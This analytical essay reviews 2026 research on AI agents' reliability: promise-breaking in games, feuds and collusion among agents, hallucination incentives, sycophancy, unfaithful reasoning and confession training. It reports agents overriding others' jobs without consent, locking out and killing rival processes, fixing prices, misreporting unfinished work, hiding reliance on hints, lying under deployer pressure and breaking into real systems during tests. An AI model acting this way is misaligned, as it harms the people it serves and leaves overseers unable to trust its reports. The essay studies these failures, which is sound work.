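*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and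 Qwen agents shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

In another setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. Teams of assistants honoured the request about half as often as a single agent did. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, depending on the model, at least one assistant made a change that went against the request. Part of the gap arises because a single agent sees everyone's requests, while a team's information is split among its members. But the assistants could message one another, as people routinely do when they arrange group meals.

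### Promises in games

Researchers can count broken promises most easily in games with fixed payoffs. Suppose five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth of enjoyment, and a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each person comes out $3 ahead. If one person switches to the expensive dish, the bill is $16 and each person pays $3.20, so the one who switched comes out $6.80 ahead and the others only $1.80. If everyone switches, each is $2 ahead. The friends do better if they all keep a promise to order the cheap dish, but each of them gains by breaking it.

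In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this game and five others. They told each model what it had announced and asked what it would do. On average, the models went against the announcement 56.6% of the time, ranging from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. But the researchers, not the models, had written the announcements, and each game lasted one round, so the models would not meet the same partners again.

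In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the others and then chose. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the restaurant game, but 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its 1,000 announcements in the effort game, but 61.9% in a game where somebody has to volunteer to accept a loss for the rest. Where agents broke the most announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans, so few were last-minute changes of mind.

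An agent that rarely breaks its announcements isn't always a good partner. When Claude and GPT agents played the restaurant game together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. They had become honest by no longer promising to order the cheap dish, and they still earned only $2 each. Llama agents playing among themselves announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning almost $3 each while breaking 98.4% of their announcements. But a lone Llama agent among four Claude agents acted as if it believed their announcements, and it earned an average of 2 cents a round while they earned $2.62.

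These announcements are weaker than promises, because "I'll have the cheap dish" only states an intention. Every agent also had instructions to maximise its own outcome. Neither study compared the models with people, who also break their word in such games. Shi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the rates as estimates for agents in real use. The wide variation is more informative than the averages, because it means a partner can't tell how far to trust an agent's word without knowing which model it is and what it stands to gain.

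### Feuds and truces

The best evidence about repairing a breach comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three agents running the same Claude model were each told to rewrite one program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed one another's processes.

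With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of these feuds ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In many of the successful runs, the agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote of a program it had hidden, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

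In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and let the best-performing version win. The losers then handed over the program. This looks a lot like what Gilbert describes, because the agents openly accepted the terms and the losers kept to them even though the result went against their own goals. But the losers abandoned their users' instructions to honour a deal those users had never approved.

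Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. In another of Anthropic's experiments, competing sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Price-fixing can count as a joint commitment on Gilbert's account, because people can jointly commit to something wicked. A developer who trains agents to keep their word to one another should expect some collusion.

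### Skill, motive or set-up

One way to find out why agents fail is to test what fixes the failure. If a clearer instruction or a better channel is enough, the agents already had most of the skill. Paliskara and colleagues tried several such changes, and the table shows three of them for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting and measure | Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | three extra instructions, including not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit | 70.5% | 95.3% |
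| Group meal or trip: special request honoured when a failed run is repeated | no checkout until the agent has read its messages | 45.5% | 73.1% |
| Shared code: value of the fixes merged before a deadline, compared with the best plan | a team lead, a known order of priority, and an early decision to drop the last fix | 81% | 97% |

Most of these failures seem to come from poor set-up. In the group bookings, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs it hadn't arrived by the time that agent paid. Poor set-up also seems to explain the sepsis teams' failures, since naming a lead largely fixed them. But when Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference. Good colleagues also do some of the organising themselves, by asking who is in charge when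 nobody has said.

Opus 4.6 seems to have broken its announcements because of its motives rather than a lack of ability. It kept its word 1,000 times out of 1,000 when honesty gave it the better outcome, but it often lied when lying was more beneficial and it was instructed to maximise its own outcome. Many people would still feel bound by what they had said, even if their employer told them to maximise profit. The agents' motives seem to depend more on the wording of the task than people's do, which makes them easier to improve but also easier to corrupt.

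The coding pairs most likely failed because they lacked skill. The two agents wanted the same result, could talk freely and gained nothing by reporting work they hadn't done, and better prompts helped only slightly. Coordination seems to improve as models become more capable. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that in two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, only agents using the most capable models worked with unfamiliar partners better than earlier specialised methods did. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams in simulated physical settings, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models' results stayed comparatively steady.

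### Who made the promise?

When the furniture company's agent tells its timber supplier on Monday that it will take a load of oak on Friday, or call by Thursday if it can't, it isn't obvious who has made the promise.

The trained model is a poor candidate for the party that made the promise. The same weights may be running in thousands of other conversations, and may also run the supplier's agent, in which case the model has made a promise to itself. The other copies have no information about the oak, and this conversation can't give them any because the weights stay fixed.

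Suppose a running copy of a language model promises to call a supplier. That copy may stop existing when the conversation ends. Or someone may duplicate it along with its memory, so that two agents remember making the promise. The supplier should get one call, but he will get none if each copy leaves it to the other.

The persona, meaning the character with a name, a manner and a set of notes, can last longer because a new copy of the model, or even a new model, can take it over. The supplier thinks he is dealing with this persona. But it has no money, and it can keep the promise only if the model playing it on Thursday finds the note about the oak.

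The company has money and a legal existence, so it is the natural party to owe the oak. But it can't call on Thursday unless someone or something inside it knows a call is due. The most workable answer is therefore for the company to owe the oak and for whoever or whatever fills the buyer's role on Thursday to make the call. Firms already divide commitments this way when a human buyer leaves and her successor keeps a promise he found in her files. This division works less well for deals that agents make on their own, such as those in the programming contest, because the people they worked for hadn't agreed to anything.

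Du and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the successor's situation. Agents on a software team had proposed and adopted rules for working together, such as requiring a review before anyone changed a shared part of the code. The researchers then gave a new project to new agents with no memory of the old one. The new team's software passed 25.4% of its tests without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The tests measured whether the programs worked, which is only indirect evidence that the agents met their obligations, and the true benefit of enforcement over text could be less than one percentage point. Still, rules attached to a role remained useful after the agents who had agreed to them were gone.

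Notes can't ensure that a new version of the model will keep its predecessor's promises, because the new version's training determines how much weight it gives them. If developers have made it more cautious about spending, it may read about the oak order and cancel it. The supplier had learned to trust the old version, and Shi and colleagues' results show how differently two models can treat the same words.

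Persistent memory would let an agent keep track of what it owes and let others look up how it has behaved. Anthropic points out that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose". Memory gives them a reputation only if the record can't easily be escaped. A company that can delete an awkward note, restore last week's copy of the memory or relaunch the same agent under a new name can benefit from a good record while avoiding the consequences of a bad one. Both parties to a contract keep a copy partly to prevent this kind of evasion, and agents' promises would need a similar safeguard.

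### Weaker forms of joint action

The philosopher Anna Strasser thinks the usual conditions for acting together are too demanding. Standard accounts require each party to have intentions about the other's intentions, and both parties to know this. Gilbert adds that the parties have obligations to each other. Young children may not meet all these conditions, yet they plainly do things together with their parents. Strasser therefore argues for weaker forms of joint action, to which the parties can contribute unequally. When a father and a small child bake a cake, he keeps track of the goal, notices when her attention wanders and takes responsibility for the oven. A person could likewise act jointly with a machine, rather than just use it as a tool, even if the machine lacks much of what a human partner has.

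The two-year-olds in Gräfenhain's study played happily with the adult, but having an agreement made no difference to how they reacted when she stopped, which supports Strasser's view. It is hard to decide where to set the lower limit, since a satnav also adapts when you miss a turning. The four signs could help, because an agent that warns you before it abandons a job, and puts things right after letting you down, does something a satnav doesn't.

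Unequal partnerships work because the more capable partner makes up for the other's weaknesses, but two agents working together have no such partner. In many of these experiments, a safety lead, a rule that blocked the checkout or the human whom the feuding agents called in had to fill that role. The safety lead was another copy of the same model, so an agent can evidently fill the role when assigned it. Agents have seldom taken it on unasked, except in cases such as the few CooperBench pairs that divided the work properly and the Mythos 5 agents that settled their feud with a contest.

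## Whether models can answer for what they say

In one CooperBench run, an agent told its partner that it had added a check to their shared program when it hadn't. That was a false statement as well as a broken promise. An agent that can't rely on its partner's reports has to inspect all the work itself.

Researchers can test epistemic responsibility, or answering for one's claims, by breaking it down into specific behaviours. Suppose a responsible colleague tells you that the last train leaves at 11:40. She is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the things she is 90% sure of are true. She says "I don't know" about lines she has never used. When you ask how she knows, she names the source she actually relied on, even if another would sound better. She changes her answer if you show her a new timetable with a different time, but not if you merely frown.

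### Why models guess

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Text prediction is part of the explanation. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Under reasonable assumptions, the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For facts without a pattern, they estimate that if 20%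 of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after training on text prediction.

This doesn't make false claims inevitable, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. But in that proof, any mismatch with the correct answer is a hallucination, which would include an honest "I don't know". So the proof shows that no model can know everything, which is also true of people.

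Models can also have a mechanism for abstaining. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a circuit that Anthropic found in one of its models. The circuit produces "I don't know" by default, and a familiar name switches it off. The model can therefore fail to abstain when it recognises the name but doesn't know the fact.

Later training could teach models to abstain more, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1/365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants high scores on such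 benchmarks has a reason to prefer models that guess. Human raters can also encourage made-up answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a learned reward that favours confident, detailed answers will also favour invented details.

The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

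Now choose a confidence threshold *t* and set *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The average becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should say "I don't know" and take its zero. If it is 90% sure, it would average 0.6 points and should answer.

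Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. They also want mainstream tests to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test does little good while the mainstream ones still reward guessing. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, since these tests still reward a guess when the search finds nothing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that people learn to admit uncertainty in "the school of hard knocks", where somebody who invents birthdays soon gets embarrassed. For models, it proposes a marking scheme, which needs no society around the learner. The comparison with people is therefore weaker support than it seems for the developmental claim that general intelligence needs a social life. The marking scheme does need an answer key, however, which much of what people ask about doesn't have.

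### What the newest models get wrong

The best public record of guessing comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, as in Kalai's rule with *t* at 0.5, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

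Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The table shows the model with the most right answers at three later dates. The last three columns are approximate because they come from subtracting rounded scores.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong answers as a share of all that weren't right |
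|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

False answers fell by about two-thirds in eight months. The real fall is probably slightly larger, because the October version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. But most of the improvement came from models answering more questions correctly. The share of questions that the leading model declined to answer hardly changed, and when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines.

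By contrast, when Google's Gemini 4 models don't have the right answer, they give a wrong one only about 4% of the time. That figure alone could mislead, because a tiny model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question. In September, a model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. But Voss (2026) notes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. It must therefore be wrong on no more than about 2% of all questions.

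Which of the two is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If Carbon gets only 45% right, it overtakes Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 3.5 points, or at a lower penalty if it gets more right. Someone writing a pub quiz would choose Fable, while someone checking drug doses might well choose Carbon. Fable might abstain more if the instructions said that mistakes would be heavily penalized.

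Newer models don't always guess less. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic also considers it dishonest for a model to give vague, heavily hedged answers to avoid controversy.

Developers' own figures warrant some caution. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI hadn't even published the number of questions. Astra's rate is lower than its predecessor's in both pairs of figures, but outsiders can't tell what the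 figures measure.

It is also hard to hold anyone to a claim that changes from one day to the next. If a model has a 99% chance of getting a simple sum right each time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting it right a hundred times in a row. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures this kind of reliability with questions that people find easy. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model got 92.4% of the questions right every time, which means it got about one in thirteen wrong at least once.

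All these questions have agreed answers, and calibration seems worse on matters of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding, from an exercise with biologists and other experts, that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Collins would expect this, because an idea's novelty depends on what experts in the field already take for granted, and his list of model failures includes claiming expertise without first assessing it.

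### Standing firm and giving way

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants factual questions, then told them they didn't think the answer was right, even when it was. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. This is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. The team traced part of it to training, because human raters and the networks that imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

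Those models are no longer in use, but companies still have an incentive to build models that flatter users. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering advice about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering advice as better and trusted the model more, so a company that tunes its model to please them would make the flattery worse.

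Developers can train models to be less sycophantic, and some do. Anthropic reports that sycophancy and hallucination fell markedly between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, though the change also led to some "wet blanket" replies. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Opus 4.7 is also much less sycophantic than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

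Pressure can also come from the company that deploys a model. Anthropic uses a test called MASK, which poses a question neutrally and then puts the model under pressure to say something else. Comparing the two answers distinguishes a lie from a mistake. Mythos 5.1 did worse under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to say something it knew to be false when the deploying company told it to and the harm seemed small. Many shop assistants do the same, but a customer can't rely on such a model for the truth about a product.

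A good test of how models respond to disagreement would report how often they back down with and without evidence, and reward the gap between the two rates. If it measured only how often a model gives in, a model that never gives in would get a perfect score. Suppose two models each say that a pipe is copper, and Tom tells them it isn't. Half the time he just says so, and half the time he shows that a magnet sticks to it. The first model backs down in 5% of cases without the magnet and 10% with it. The second backs down in 30% and 90%. A sycophancy test would favour the first model, even though only the second pays much attention to evidence.

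It is also hard to say when an objection is baseless. If Tom has dealt in scrap metal for thirty years, his saying "that's not copper" is some evidence, even if he gives no reason. A model that has never met Tom has to judge from what he types how far to trust him, and anyone can claim to be a scrap dealer.

### The reason given and the reason used

Models now write out their reasoning at length, but this reasoning can leave out what led them to an answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint was almost certainly the reason. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When they didn't mention it, the models usually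 argued for the answer as if they had worked it out themselves.

Both models are old, and the rate depends on training. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews such work and finds that written reasoning often misrepresents what produced the answer, and that larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones. A longer explanation is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

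People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose a pair towards the right of the row, but when the researchers asked why, they talked about the knit and the feel, and nobody mentioned position. We still hold people responsible for their choices, so answering for a claim can't require perfect insight into one's own mind.

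Whether a stated reason actually led to a claim may matter less than it seems, because a reason can support a claim without having caused it. Suppose Priya tells Tom that a pipe is copper and points to its colour, but she really said so because her uncle had told her. The colour is still decent evidence, and Tom can check it. Similarly, a proof is just as valid if the mathematician guessed the result before proving it.

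The real cause of an answer matters when nobody can check the reason given for it. A doctor who says that a scan looks clear, and that a faint shadow on it is harmless, is asking the patient to trust her judgement. If she was actually convinced by a note in the file saying "probably fine", the patient has only one independent opinion, not the two he thought he had. A model that hides its reliance on hints can mislead people in the same way, especially in fields where they most need its judgement.

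### Training models to own up

Developers may be able to train a model to report faults that its reasoning doesn't reveal. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method they call *confessions*. A version of GPT-5 answers as usual, then writes a separate report that lists the instructions it had to follow, how far it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated on a test of its code loses no reward by admitting it.

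On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its faults, but if it had misbehaved in only a tenth of them, it would have failed to confess to 44%. The model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

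*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method by Li and colleagues, who trained a model to admit simple factual mistakes and found that it then also admitted to hidden goals that other researchers had given it for testing. This is encouraging because it suggests that admitting faults is to some extent a general habit. The paper's own method trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly. Developers switch these on only after the model has finished its answer, so the training can't change how the model normally behaves. This protects performance, but the result is more like an inspector reviewing someone else's work than a speaker retracting her own words.

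Some evidence suggests that a model's reports about its own behaviour depend on what it does, and don't only echo its training data. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this on a model that was learning to switch into French when it met a secret trigger. The model almost never reported the habit until it had acquired it, about three-quarters of the way through training, and then reported it more than half the time. If the reports were only an echo, they should have appeared as soon as the model saw the French examples. The test covered one habit at five points in one training run.

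Ordinary training has also made agents more honest about their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test of how models summarise code they have just written. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the rate of dishonest summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If the CooperBench agents had reported their work this honestly, their partners would have known that the check was missing.

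*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) examines the failures that Anthropic documented in 886 of its own sessions with Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In September 2026 Anthropic also assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems because tests were set up incorrectly. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

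Testers were partly to blame for those models' false belief. But a responsible investigator who finds signs that the premises are wrong stops and asks, and an honest report afterwards can't make up for failing to do that. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Whether reliable answers amount to knowledge

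Even if models become reliable on all these measures, philosophers would still disagree about whether the models know what they say. *Reliabilists* hold that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. On this view, a toddler knows that her mother is in the room, although she can't defend the claim. *Internalists* think that a knower must have access to good reasons for the belief.

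The internalists' best-known example is Laurence BonJour's Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. He comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people feel that he doesn't know this, since from his own point of view the belief is a hunch.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that reliability is enough for passing knowledge on, but producing knowledge takes reflection. A reflective knower understands the basis on which a claim counts as true. Where she doesn't, she consistently checks how reliable her sources are. She also has a duty to do both within her field. Hila argues that language models only transmit claims whose basis people have already established, and worries that people who take reliable answers from a machine will stop working out the reasons for themselves, until too few people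 are able to.

The worry about people may well be right, but the claim about models is out of date. An AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and nobody had established the basis for it before. An internalist can still deny that the AI understood its proof. But then the first condition requires more than the ability to state the grounds, fill in every step and find the errors, and Hila would need to say what else it requires.

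The experiments bear most directly on Hila's second condition. A model that bluffs is worse off than Norman, because it isn't even reliable. One that answers correctly but can't tell its knowledge from its guesses is much like him. A model that abstains on the right questions has some sensitivity to its own reliability, which Norman lacks. Gemini 4 Carbon appears to have a good deal of this sensitivity on factual questions, and Mythos 5 had too little in Anthropic's sessions.

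Richardson and colleagues would resist this conclusion. They think intelligence is a process of trying, failing and revising, which includes being answerable to others. In their view, models that decline to answer have so far only *displayed* engagement with uncertainty. The distinction is fair, since a model could learn to say "I don't know" whenever a question looks obscure. Researchers can test for that by giving it obscure questions it can answer and familiar-looking ones it can't. If it still abstains only on the ones it can't answer, it is hard to say what real engagement with uncertainty would require beyond that.

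No experiment can establish the third condition, because a test can show that a model checks its sources every time but not that it has a *duty* to. Reliabilists hold that knowledge doesn't require such a duty, but Hila holds that it does, and so makes the status claim part of the definition of a knower.

### When someone else bears the consequences

By June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 American court cases involving citations that AI had fabricated, compared with about 200 a year earlier. Voss reports that one court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 cases that didn't exist and eight invented quotations. The penalty fell on the lawyers, who had vouched for the text, and not on the model. Vouching for a model's text is how people usually fill what Sparrow and Flenady call the testimony gap.

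This doesn't mean that a model could never be responsible. Employers often pay for their employees' mistakes, but the employees are still to blame. Consequences for the developer can also improve the model. A developer who loses customers over invented citations has a reason to penalize wrong answers more heavily in training, and the next model will invent fewer. This can be as effective as embarrassment at getting true answers.

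Kalai's rule leaves the developer to decide how careful the model should be, but the developer and the user have different things to lose from a wrong answer. Suppose a company trains its model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, because users find a hesitant assistant annoying. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together would want it to be at least 99% sure, which under Kalai's rule means penalizing a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one is rewarded. A pharmacist would adjust to the patient without being told, partly because she would have to face him, and perhaps a court, if she was wrong. A model could learn to adjust too, but the patient has no say in how it learns and often can't find out what threshold it uses. If he corrects the model, the next patient will still get the old answer unless the developer sees the complaint and acts on it.

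## What the social argument implies for AGI from language models

Whether a lack of social ability would keep language models from becoming AGI depends on what critics think general intelligence requires. For example, a model may be able to identify which medicines interact even though it never has to face a patient it has misled.

### From "not a responsible speaker" to "not able to do the work"

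The status claim holds that nothing counts as thinking or asserting unless others can hold it to account. To get from there to a prediction about technology, a critic has to argue roughly like this:

1. A responsible speaker is one whom others can hold to account.
2. Nobody can hold a language model to account.
3. So a language model is not a responsible speaker.
4. So language models will not soon do the work that responsible speakers do.

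The last step follows only if the work itself requires the status, and most work doesn't. A model that helped to design OpenAI's Jalapeño chip did engineers' work, though nobody could have held it to account for a faulty chip. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that about a month before a deadline, the engineers had a set of improvements from the model that they hadn't studied closely. Because they could verify that the design was correct, they spent the month getting more improvements from the model. When they finally read the changes, they found many that had been on their own list but that they would never have got round to.

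Brockman also says that accountability is at the core of what is unique to people and that they should keep it, but he thinks we have entered "the AGI era". These two opinions are consistent only if a system can be AGI without being accountable.

The status claim, if true, would bar models from certain posts, such as judge or company director, but would not limit their capabilities. It could still slow their adoption. For example, a hospital that needs a doctor to sign off on every diagnosis can use models only as fast as its doctors are willing to sign.

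The performance claim implies a limit on capability, but only on tasks that need social abilities, and only while models lack them. A model that teaches badly may still design excellent chips, and its bad teaching wouldn't delay that work. But bad teaching would be enough to disqualify it as AGI under a definition that covers the whole range of cognitive tasks.

If the developmental claim is true, developers are training models in the wrong way and will have to raise them among people or other agents. The claim can't hold for every part of intelligence, because models with no social upbringing have already proved theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove. It could hold for the judgement that Collins's physicists showed when they ignored the fringe paper. Even then, it might not delay AGI for long, because a developer could put one agent through an apprenticeship and copy it,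 whereas a human community has to socialise each newcomer separately. Collins could answer that this kind of knowledge is local and keeps changing, so every field would need its own apprentice and the copies would become outdated. Training new apprentices would be expensive, but a company that trains a single model on more than 100,000 chips could perhaps afford it.

### The case that AGI is near

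OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that people may later decide that AGI was created at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He had already said in April, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI".

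A few days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. Both executives profit if people believe them, so it makes sense to check the evidence, but the profit motive alone is no reason to think they are wrong.

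The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them named a definition or a test, and assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. Some of these call for social ability. Turing's imitation game is a conversation, and Nilsson's employment test measures whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid to do. For the imitation game, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models because nobody had run it on Astra. The society also points out that a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, not about Astra.

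The most striking result in the comparison is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. People can solve all the games. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The two set-ups differ in what Astra could retain between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard one gives every company's model the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The standard score is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the 99.9% score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person who forgot everything but her notes between moves would also do worse. ARC Prize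 still thinks a future AGI should manage in the standard set-up too.

With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and calls Astra meaningful progress but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games are small and their rules never vary. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When testers let Astra run code, it wrote a program for this maze, patrol_solver.py, and didn't need to reason about the guards' intentions.

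Another measure is the length of task that agents can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR updated its estimates in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, models would be finishing 400-hour tasks, or ten weeks' work, by late 2027.

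A model with a horizon of a week still fails half of the week-long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) took people eight hours or more, though the November update added much longer ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so recent growth in the horizon probably reflects real gains.

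A week-long software task also differs from most people's working week, because nobody involved changes their mind partway through and the agent doesn't have to find out whether the sales team will accept the new design.

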